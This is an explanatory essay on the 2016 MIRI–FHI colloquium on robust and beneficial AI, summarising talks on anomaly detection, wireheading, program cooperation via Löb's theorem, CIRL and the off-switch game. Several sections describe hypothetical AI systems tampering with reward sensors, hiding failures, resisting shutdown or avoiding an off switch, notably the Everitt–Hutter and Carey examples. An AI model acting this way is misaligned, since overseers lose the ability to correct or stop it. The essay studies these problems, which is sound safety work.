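# The 2016 Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI as field-building

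## Why was the colloquium held, and how was it run?

The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI) was a programme of talks and workshops on how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable and safe. It ran from 27 May to 17 June 2016 in Berkeley, California, at the offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted it jointly with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. The two institutes wanted AI researchers from universities and industry to meet, and perhaps work with, theorists who studied the long-term risks of advanced AI. This was field-building, which is work meant to increase the number of researchers on a problem and the ties between them rather than to solve the problem directly.

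### The two hosts

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. It changed its name and turned to technical research in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed its work in 2016. It was still small. Malo Bourgon (2016) reported in *2015 in review* that the research team grew from three people to six during 2015, on contributions of about $1.58 million. MIRI had also moved to larger offices and gained two well-known professors as research advisers, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell. It had tried to reach academics before the colloquium. In 2015 it hosted six summer workshops and helped organise a ten-week seminar series at UC Berkeley on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests.

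The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a university institute whose remit extended beyond technical AI safety. Its annual review for 2016 also named biotechnology safety and AI strategy among its core research areas. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had written *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that did much to stir interest in AI safety. Another FHI researcher, Stuart Armstrong, was working with Google DeepMind on learning agents that a human overseer can safely interrupt. FHI and MIRI held a joint workshop in May 2016, shortly before the colloquium, which FHI (2016) summarised as ranging from AI policy to "an enormous array of technical AI control topics". MIRI probably did most of the practical work for the colloquium, since it supplied the rooms, took the applications and reimbursed the travel. On its website, FHI called the event MIRI's series, "co-hosted" with FHI.

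### Two ways of working on AI

MIRI's main research programme, agent foundations, was the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making by agents, meaning systems that choose actions to pursue goals. Most AI researchers studied programs they could build, run and measure. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued for putting theory first. A system smarter than its designers may find strategies they never imagined, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and designers also need a formal account of the problem they want the system to solve. They drew an analogy with computer chess, for which Claude Shannon described an ideal player in 1950 that searches all possible continuations. No machine can do this, but with that description, programmers knew what their practical shortcuts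 were approximating.

A typical problem from this agenda is that of logical counterfactuals. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In ordinary causal reasoning, a player treats the opponent's move as fixed. Defecting then earns 3 points instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so the player should defect. But if both players are copies of one deterministic program, they must make the same move, even though neither can affect the other. The only possible outcomes are then (2, 2) and (1, 1), so cooperating is better.

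To get that answer, the program has to work out what would happen if it cooperated. If it in fact defects, it is reasoning about an output that its own code rules out. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory of how to reason this way. They also could not say when two players stop being logically connected, for example if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

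By contrast, researchers can make progress by experiment on the problem of how a learning system can recognise that a new case falls outside what its training taught it. An example comes from the laboratory of Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A classifier there learned to tell types of bug apart on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it did so by the size of the bubbles in the slides. The slides for different bugs came from different days, and bubble size varied with the day. Researchers can test for this kind of failure by preparing fresh slides on another day and counting the errors, but they have no comparable error rate for a proposed theory of logical counterfactuals.

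MIRI and mainstream machine learning researchers were divided socially as well as technically. Open Philanthropy worried about MIRI's "limited engagement with mainstream academia" and found that only one of MIRI's staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning. It also believed that the way MIRI communicated had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of alignment or afraid of being associated with it. This account comes largely from one side, since Open Philanthropy's technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were leading their own safety agenda based on present-day machine learning. Open Philanthropy still supported MIRI, giving it $500,000 and crediting it with describing the alignment problem in depth when very few others did.

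### A machine learning agenda

MIRI was already moving towards work on machine learning. On 4 May, about three weeks before the colloquium opened, MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS). Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. The agenda was meant for the case in which methods much like the machine learning of the time lead to machines with general reasoning ability. In slides for an August workshop, MIRI (2016) added the assumptions that such machines might arrive within 20 years and that research on "task-directed" AI, which carries out limited jobs on instruction, was useful and feasible.

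Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight research topics:

1. *Inductive ambiguity identification*: getting a system to notice when its training data leave a case undecided, and to ask a person.
2. *Robust human imitation*: training a system to do what a trusted person would do in a complex task.
3. *Informed oversight*: getting a system to act in ways that a human can accurately judge. A program that writes stories might, for instance, have to report which works it copied from.
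4. *Generalizable environmental goals*: giving a system a goal about the world instead of its sensors, so that it puts a sandwich in the room and not a picture of one in front of the camera.
5. *Conservative concepts*: teaching a system to avoid odd borderline cases. Asked for screwdrivers, it should make ordinary ones, even if minute ones are cheaper and technically count.
6. *Impact measures*: discouraging large side effects, such as stripping nearby houses for materials, while allowing the effects that people want.
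7. *Mild optimization*: getting a system to stop once it has done a job well enough, without spending every available resource on doing it perfectly.
8. *Averting instrumental incentives*: removing the reasons that a system would otherwise have to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist shutdown.

Several of these topics started from methods that machine learning researchers already had. For the first, Taylor and colleagues pointed to "Knows What It Knows" learning, a framework from 2008. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. It classifies a new case if they all agree, and otherwise outputs a special symbol for "ambiguous" so that a person can supply the label. Under the right conditions, it requests only a limited number of labels and makes no critical errors. But efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee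 holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct. A learning theorist could work on extending the method to neural networks without already being interested in superintelligence.

Other topics were much less developed. One proposal for measuring impact, from Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, starts with a summary *V* of the state of the world. The system predicts what *V* will be if it follows its plan π and if it follows a "null" policy ∅. The impact of π is the distance between the two probability distributions. This measure does not distinguish wanted from unwanted consequences. A system told to build a house with low impact could reduce its measured impact by finishing the house and then keeping the owner out of it.

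In May, MIRI argued that its new agenda was better suited to collaboration with AI researchers than its recent results in logical uncertainty or game theory, because the agenda had more obvious connections to the leading approaches in AI. When it set out its strategy in August, MIRI (2016) listed the agenda's potential to encourage alignment work among machine learning researchers as one of several reasons for starting it.

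The programme was still not mainstream. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) placed it between agent foundations and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the agenda that Amodei and Olah led. Agent foundations begins with the least understood long-term problems, while "Concrete Problems" begins with those most applicable to current systems. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI had much advantage over others in work so close to ordinary machine learning.

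### Questions from outside MIRI

MIRI built the colloquium around the kinds of technical questions found in the research priorities and grants of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, rather than around either agenda. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), published in March before MIRI had made AAMLS public, invited researchers to work on such questions and named transparency, error-tolerance and preference specification. Preference specification means giving an AI system goals, or a way of learning goals, that match what people want.

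FLI had by then assembled a much broader group than MIRI's. In January 2015 it issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed. FLI then ran a grant programme. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that it chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

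The priorities came from *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in 2015. The article divides the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible fails on validity if it repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means ensuring that a person can correct it once it is running.

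These headings apply to self-driving cars as readily as to superintelligence, and Russell and colleagues discussed them for both the short and the long term. In the long-term part, they included several of MIRI's questions and cited its 2014 agenda. MIRI's interests were a few items in a long list, and a researcher could accept the list without accepting MIRI's view of which items mattered most.

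That was useful to outsiders because many could bring work they were already doing. The first topic listed for the colloquium's transparency week, under Dietterich's name, was "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". Etopia News (2015) gave the same title for the project that his FLI grant would support. The programme also included MIRI's own subjects, among them a paper on value learning by its executive director, Nate Soares. The colloquium's name shared FLI's phrase "robust and beneficial", which plausibly made the invitation easier to accept for researchers wary of MIRI, though MIRI did not give this as a reason.

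The choice looks deliberate given the other programme in the same announcement. From 19 June to 3 July, MIRI ran a fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, which MIRI described as "a crash course on MIRI's active research projects". The previous year's edition had led to several hires. Newcomers could learn MIRI's agenda there, so the colloquium could focus on people with their own agendas. The colloquium's stated goal was "to spark new conversations and collaborations" among safety-conscious AI scientists of varied backgrounds.

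### Themes and format

MIRI's event page, *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, divided the programme into four themed weeks. The first week, on transparency, covered how well people could understand the inner workings of AI systems without making the systems less capable. MIRI put it first because many other approaches to safety depend on it. The second week was on robustness and error-tolerance. The standard guarantees of learning theory no longer hold when new data differ from the training data, and a system that can plan may have an incentive to hide a failure that would lead its operators to shut it down, so the organisers wanted methods that would let people catch mistakes quickly.

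The third week covered preference specification, the long-standing problem of getting a program to do what its author means rather than what the author literally wrote. The fourth and last week, on agent models and multi-agent dilemmas, covered systems whose actions change their surroundings. For example, a widely used spam filter changes the spam it receives, because spammers adapt to it. That week's game theory and decision theory brought it closer to agent foundations than any other week.

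In a full week, Wednesday to Friday were set aside for talks, with one to three a day in slots at 11 am, noon and 2 pm. A talk lasted between 20 and 55 minutes, depending on its subject, and questions and discussion filled the rest of the slot. Afternoons were free after the last talk. The talks were for finding out what other people were working on; MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) described the colloquium's purpose as bringing scientists together "to share their recent work".

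MIRI intended the weekend workshops to extend knowledge and begin collaborations, "as opposed to presenting existing research". After a few short opening talks, the participants drew up their own list of topics and split into small groups. These groups were "provisional and fluid", in MIRI's words, so people could move to wherever they were most useful. The participants, rather than the hosts, therefore chose the problems, and work on a problem continued only if several people wanted to pursue it.

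Mondays and Tuesdays had almost no schedule. Attendees could use the time as they liked, with breakout rooms and whiteboards for discussion. The venue was open from 10 am to 7 pm, with lunch and dinner on site, which kept people in the building and talking between sessions. The schedule was different in the first week, which had one day of talks and a weekend workshop, and for the last workshop, which took a single Friday.

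The terms of entry made the colloquium easier to attend. Anyone could apply, and the same form let applicants propose a talk or discussion topic. They could come for the whole programme, one workshop or part of a day, which mattered for academics and company researchers who could not spare three weeks. Entry and meals were free. MIRI offered some attendees a hotel room a block away and paid travel costs for a selected few. It also advertised the programme as finishing the day before the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, so visitors from abroad could attend both on one trip.

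Because of this openness, a workshop group could not count on seeing the same people the following week. The colloquium also took up MIRI researchers' time. In August, MIRI counted it among the writing and coordination work that had taken up large portions of the first half of 2016, and Soares was looking forward to a few months of uninterrupted research at the end of the year.

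## Who spoke, and what did they argue?

MIRI's event page lists 18 talks. Most of the speakers were university computer scientists, and the page gives a company affiliation for only one, Francesca Rossi of IBM.

| Week | Speaker | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Redirecting AI towards provably beneficial systems |
| 1 | Alan Fern | Oregon State | Recognising and explaining uncertainty |
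| 1 | Francesca Rossi | IBM Research | Moral preferences |
| 1 | Tom Dietterich | Oregon State | Open issues in AI transparency |
| 2 | Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Probabilistic inference with accuracy guarantees |
| 2 | Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Training aligned reinforcement learning agents |
| 2 | Jim Babcock | None listed | Secure environments for testing advanced AI |
| 2 | Bart Selman | Cornell | Machine reasoning and planning |
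| 2 | Jessica Taylor | MIRI | The AAMLS agenda |
| 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | UC Berkeley | Agents that let people switch them off |
| 3 | Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA (Switzerland) | Teaching an agent understanding and values |
| 3 | Jan Leike | FHI | General reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Tom Everitt | Australian National University | Avoiding wireheading |
| 3 | Jaan Altosaar | Princeton and Columbia | Variational inference |
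| 4 | Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | Autonomous agents in financial markets |
| 4 | Stefano Albrecht | UT Austin | Checking one's models of other agents |
| 4 | Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Reduced-impact AI |
| 4 | Andrew Critch | MIRI | Cooperation between programs that read each other's code |

MIRI counted 17 talks and four weekend workshops in its August 2016 recap, but 18 talks and three weekend workshops in its review of the year (MIRI, 2017). The event page lists 18 talks, three weekend workshops and a fourth workshop held on a single Friday. The count of 17 may leave out Altosaar's talk, the only one missing from MIRI's list of talks with public video or slides.

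Seven of the speakers worked on making existing AI methods more reliable, four on learning what people want, and four on formal theories of agents. Taylor, Babcock and Hadfield-Menell fit these groups less neatly.

### Making existing methods reliable

Fern and Dietterich were studying what a system should do when it meets something its designers left out. Dietterich had given an address on the subject in February 2016, which he published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In it, he distinguished "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A program for medical diagnosis deals with a known unknown when it estimates which disease on its list explains a patient's symptoms. A disease missing from the list is an unknown unknown, and the program assigns no probability to it.

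Designers cannot solve the problem by completing the list, because nobody can write down every condition on which an action depends. For example, a car will not start with a potato in its tail pipe, but few models of a car include that condition. A fuller model also needs more training data.

Dietterich's group ran into this problem with a vision system that sorted freshwater insects into 54 groups for surveys of stream health. The system did well on test images, but a net dragged through a real stream also collects leaves, twigs and other species. Standard training divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so the system had to assign every image to one of the insect groups, even an image of a twig. The group tried having it abstain when its confidence was low. It still rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects as novel and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects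 as familiar, with the cut-off set so that the two error rates were equal.

The group's answer was to put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how much each input differs from the training examples, and the system declines to classify any input that scores above a threshold. Dietterich described a test in which a detector trained only on the letters A and B had to flag the letters C to Z. It did better than conformal prediction, an established method for attaching reliable confidence levels to a classifier's outputs. But to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

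More training data does not necessarily help a classifier detect objects from classes it was not trained on. Kumar's profile *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016) describes experiments by Dietterich's group with conformal prediction on such classes. As the training set grew, one algorithm's confidence that the new examples belonged to the old classes became very high. The profile, evidently updated later, also describes a 2018 method for choosing a threshold that guarantees, with high probability, that the detector will catch a chosen share of novel objects, such as 99%. The method requires an unlabelled sample of real inputs and an estimate of how many are novel, which must not be too low.

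An alarm also has to make sense to the person who receives it. Fern's slides covered *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, which is about helping an analyst decide whether an unusual case is a real threat. The detector has learned a density that is high where normal data are common. It first shows the analyst the feature of the case with the lowest density, then the feature that gives the lowest density in combination with the first, and so on until the analyst can decide. The fewer features the analyst needs, the better the explanation. This ordering beat a random one, and the team preferred it among the four methods they tried. But they could not run large experiments with real analysts and used classifiers as stand-ins, so the results give little evidence of whether people would find the explanations useful.

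In the slides for his workshop talk, *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (2016), Dietterich recalled that buyers of expert systems in the 1980s insisted on an "explanation facility" and then never used it. He argued that people will trust a system after very little experience, perhaps because they assume that it works from broad principles when it has memorised thousands of cases. He suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps users predict what the system will do and know when not to trust it. He also warned that some learned behaviour may have no short description, so a short explanation could not accurately describe how it works.

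The other speakers in this group said less about advanced AI itself. Ermon wanted guarantees for probabilistic inference, where the usual approximations often work well but come with no bound on their error. Selman spoke about programs that reason and plan, which he called "non-human intelligence". In an excerpt in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on robustness and error-tolerance* (2016), he said that Microsoft, Intel and IBM were pushing hard to develop these programs for software verification, and that he expected the progress to feed back into AI. According to Dietterich, the size of the logic problems that such programs could solve in a fixed time grew a thousandfold between 1998 and 2010.

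Wellman talked about stock trading, where algorithms already made a large fraction of the trades and researchers could study their effects on market stability directly. Albrecht pointed out that agents often plan around a model of another agent without ever checking it, and offered a statistical test for detecting when the model is wrong. Altosaar gave an ordinary machine learning talk about a way to stop one approximation method from "turning off" parts of a model after a bad start. He found that using more of the model did not improve its performance. The talk's connection to safety is hard to see, but the colloquium was open to people who did not describe their work as safety research.

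### Learning what people want

A system can be reliable in all these ways and still pursue the wrong goal. In his opening keynote, Russell called for a "fundamental reorientation" of AI towards provably beneficial systems and answered critics who saw no need for one. He also discussed his recent work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a robot and a human are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is.

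Rossi argued that people will not let machines care for the elderly or advise doctors unless they trust the machines to behave in morally acceptable ways. She thought AI researchers' existing formal methods for representing preferences were a reasonable place to start, since an ethical theory also ranks actions. She acknowledged that combining morality with preferences raises further problems, both for individuals and for groups.

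Christiano discussed the gap between the reward an agent receives and what its designers want. In his words, "We don't really care about what reward the agent sees". He supposed that a utility function *U*, which nobody can observe or write down, scores a transcript of the agent's behaviour by its consequences. The same transcript might occur in many places, so *U* has to average over them. Steunebrink hoped to close the gap by teaching the agent. It would gradually learn how the world works, what people mean and which values to follow, from instructions that may be incomplete or contradictory. He expected "a long road of gradual teaching and testing", and his abstract describes a goal more than a result.

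### Formal theories of agents

Leike, whom MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* described as a recent addition to FHI, spoke about general reinforcement learning. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, that the present state contains everything it needs from the past, and that it can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops all three assumptions. Without them, it is unclear how much an agent should explore, or even what it means for an agent to be optimal. Leike focused on these questions rather than on practical algorithms.

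Armstrong asked how to make AI safe without first working out how to give it the right values. One option was the low-impact approach, whose difficulties with unwanted side effects came up earlier. Another was an AI whose goals concern only a virtual world of its own.

Everitt's talk was about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could alter its sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board.

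One remedy is to give the agent a utility function, which scores states of the world directly. The agent then gains nothing by tampering with the sensor, because the sensor reading doesn't affect the score. But somebody has to write the function, and that is very hard for a goal such as making people happy.

Everitt and Hutter kept the reward but treated it as evidence about a utility function the agent does not know. The agent starts with a probability *C(u)* for each candidate function *u*. When it reaches a state *s* and receives a reward *r*, it discards every candidate that gives *s* a score other than *r*. It then uses the remaining candidates to value the state.

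On its own, this changes nothing, because the candidates still possible after the agent sees a reward of *r* all score the state at *r*. The agent still does best by making *r* as large as possible. In one of the paper's examples, the chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. The true function *u*₁ scores these at 0 and −1, while a mistaken candidate *u*₂ scores them at 0 and 1, as if losing were the aim. The agent gives *u*₁ a probability of 2/3 and *u*₂ a probability of 1/3. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will see a reward of 1 after a loss. Only *u*₂ gives a loss that score, so the agent will become certain of *u*₂ and value the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose and tamper.

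To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restricted the actions that the agent may choose. The agent can predict its reward in a state *s* in two ways. *B(r | s)* is its probability of observing the reward *r*, taking any tampering into account. *C(r | s)* is its probability that *r* is the true utility of *s*, which it finds by adding up *C(u)* for all the candidates that score *s* at *r*. An action is allowed only if

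*B(r | s) = C(r | s)*

for every reward *r* and every state *s* to which the action might lead. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because *B* makes a reward of 1 certain and *C* gives it a probability of only 1/3.

For allowed actions, the reward drops out of the calculation. If the agent averages over the rewards that it might see, weighted by their probabilities, its expected future belief in each candidate equals its present belief. The value of an action *a* is then

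*V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)*,

where the sum runs over states and candidate functions, and *B(s | a)* is the probability that *a* leads to *s*. Losing with an honest sensor is worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward that it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compared this to looking for milk in a fridge: deciding to look should not change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing it should.

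The designer never has to list the actions that count as tampering, but must make *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter showed how to do this in small cases, starting from a few situations known to be free of tampering, and left the general problem open. Their proof covers one action followed by one reward, not a sequence. The constraint also doesn't exclude all tampering. In the neutral position both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the agent could jam its sensor at 0 and still satisfy the constraint, though it would gain nothing by doing so. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states and 10 candidate functions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum reward, while under most settings the constraint limited the new agent to states with an accurate sensor. This confirms the mathematics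 but doesn't show that the method would work in a system of realistic size.

### Cooperation between programs

Critch returned to the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example, but for two programs that play once and can read each other's source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) begins with a program, described by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies get 2 points each. If one programmer substitutes a program that defects, the other copy defects too and the substitute gets only 1, so neither programmer has a reason to switch.

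The test checks the program's text rather than its behaviour. If someone adds a comment to one copy or rewrites it in another programming language, the two will defect against each other even though their strategy hasn't changed.

Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches all mathematical proofs of up to *k* characters for one that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

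Two FairBots cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both will search up to their limits and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write □*p* for "*p* is provable". Löb's theorem is

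□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*.

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that *p* is true if *p* is provable, then it can prove *p* itself. Let *p* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of *p*, so anyone who reads the code can prove that *p* is true if *p* is provable. It follows that *p* is provable, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

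This argument, which earlier researchers had used, works for idealised agents that can search forever. A real program has to stop, and the proof might be longer than its limit. Critch's theorem solves this problem. Let *p(k)* be the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate, and let □ₖ mean "provable in at most *k* characters". If the system can prove □ₖ*p(k)* → *p(k)* for all *k*, then it can also prove *p(k)* for every *k* above some threshold. For large enough *k*, the proof fits within the limit because a single general proof covers all large values. Applying it to a particular value takes little more than the space to write that number down, which grows only with the logarithm of *k*, while the limit grows with *k* itself.

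The same holds for any two programs that meet a fairness condition, roughly that a proof of the opponent's cooperation is enough to make them cooperate, even if they differ in code, language and limits. Soares and Fallenstein had left open whether two players remain logically connected when they run the same algorithm in different languages. For programs that meet this condition, they do. But FairBot follows a fixed rule and never works out what would happen if it defected, so the theorem does not supply the missing theory of logical counterfactuals. The theorem also limits the length of the proofs but not the time needed to find them, and a blind search through every text of *k* characters takes time that grows exponentially with *k*.

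### Who was meeting whom?

MIRI and FHI each supplied two of the 18 speakers. Taylor spoke about machine learning, so Critch's talk was the only one squarely on agent foundations. Leike's talk, on general reinforcement learning, came close. In *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI* (2017), Critch listed the robust cooperation result and a paper Leike wrote with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein as highlights of MIRI's work. But general reinforcement learning had its own literature, and Leike could present it without MIRI's framework.

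Judging by the talks, the colloquium did more to introduce MIRI and FHI to outside research than to present their own. That fits MIRI's later description of it as part of "engaging more heavily with the wider AI community". The workshops and free afternoons may have made the exchange more even, since MIRI's researchers were there throughout.

Some of the guests already had ties to MIRI. Russell and Selman advised it, and Christiano had co-written one of the earlier papers on cooperation between idealised programs with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In a February 2016 paper, before the colloquium, Critch wrote that Christiano's belief that a bounded version should exist had strongly influenced the decision to look for one. Guests from ordinary machine learning, such as Fern, Ermon and Altosaar, probably had the most to learn about the hosts' theoretical work.

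Listeners might have found some of the ideas familiar. Three of the methods treat a mismatch as a warning. Fern's detector compares a new input with the data the system knows, Albrecht's agent compares another agent's behaviour with its model of that agent, and Everitt's constraint compares the reward an agent expects to see with the reward its candidate utility functions predict. But Everitt's and Critch's theorems are useful only if real systems satisfy their assumptions, and a machine learning researcher could have pressed Everitt on where *B* and *C* would come from in practice.

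The timetable made such exchanges less likely. The four talks on formal theories of agents, by Leike, Everitt, Armstrong and Critch, all fell on or after 9 June, so anyone who came only for the first two weeks would have missed them. According to Kumar, Fern and Dietterich presented on the opening weekend, 27–29 May, and Dietterich spoke at a White House workshop in Washington on 6–7 June.

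## What came out of the joint work?

In its August 2016 recap, MIRI listed ten things that participants had worked on or talked about. Most were discussions, and only one involved building something, a set of test environments for learning agents. The workshop on preference specification, held on 11–12 June, "attracted the most excitement and activity". Its participants had new work to discuss, including CIRL, which Russell had presented in the opening keynote. On 8 June, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a PhD student who had developed CIRL with Russell and two other Berkeley researchers, had also described a robot that lets people switch it off.

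### Letting the human decide

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using this method to give robots human goals. A robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to seek coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching, but people who want to teach usually behave differently. CIRL was designed to avoid both flaws. The human knows a parameter θ that determines the shared reward, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, even though nobody has programmed either behavior as a goal.

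In one of their examples, a human makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two, worth 1.04. But a robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would then infer only that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second.

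Hadfield-Menell's talk applied this framework to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction, including being switched off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since in Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The published version, *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), gives a robot three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

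Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

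Deferring to a perfect human is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action in the 40% of cases in which it would be worth −10. If the human errs with probability *e*, deferring beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − *e*) by deferring, so any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

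This explains why some participants discussed corrigibility "as a value-of-information problem", in MIRI's words. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good or bad. In decision theory, free information never lowers the expected value of a rational choice, and it has positive value if it might change that choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their theorem for a rational human "exactly analogous" to this result. The analogy also shows that the incentive disappears when the robot has nothing left to learn from the human's decision.

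They also considered a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

*Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)*.

Here *π(U)* is the probability that the human allows the action, *π′* is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes the robot wait, provided that the human's choices track the value of the action. A strong prior opinion and frequent overruling make it less likely to wait. Sometimes people would want a robot that doesn't wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler should not be able to switch it off.

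Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions available. The model also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide whether to act.

The abstract of the June talk already contained the main results on rational humans, robots without uncertainty, and normally distributed beliefs. The colloquium therefore gave the work an audience before it appeared in print in November, but did not produce the central theorems. The paper's acknowledgements list only funders. By contrast, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extended the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, credits a MIRIx workshop, part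 of a series of events that MIRI supported.

### Carey's objection

MIRI's staff were not persuaded that uncertainty was enough. In its review of 2016, MIRI reported spending time "discussing and critiquing" Hadfield-Menell's proposal and promised to share its thoughts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presented an objection that September, with MIRI's financial support and comments from Soares. MIRI later listed the paper among its noteworthy work of 2017. Ryan Carey joined MIRI's staff after the colloquium. The critique could plausibly have begun at the workshop, but there is no source for this.

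Carey asked what happens if the robot's uncertainty is wrong. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if a hidden parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot counts the −50 as +54. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it expects at least 2 whatever it believes about θ. An order to shut down only changes its beliefs about θ, so it has no reason to obey. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. That is more than all the other cases can add, so the humans would do better not to use the robot.

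Directly programming the robot to obey every shutdown order helps at first. The human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot does something else, which earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. Carey tried two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a sound robot shut down instead of doing anything useful. The second compensates the robot for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down once it has reached the button. This works if avoiding the button carries a slight disadvantage, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

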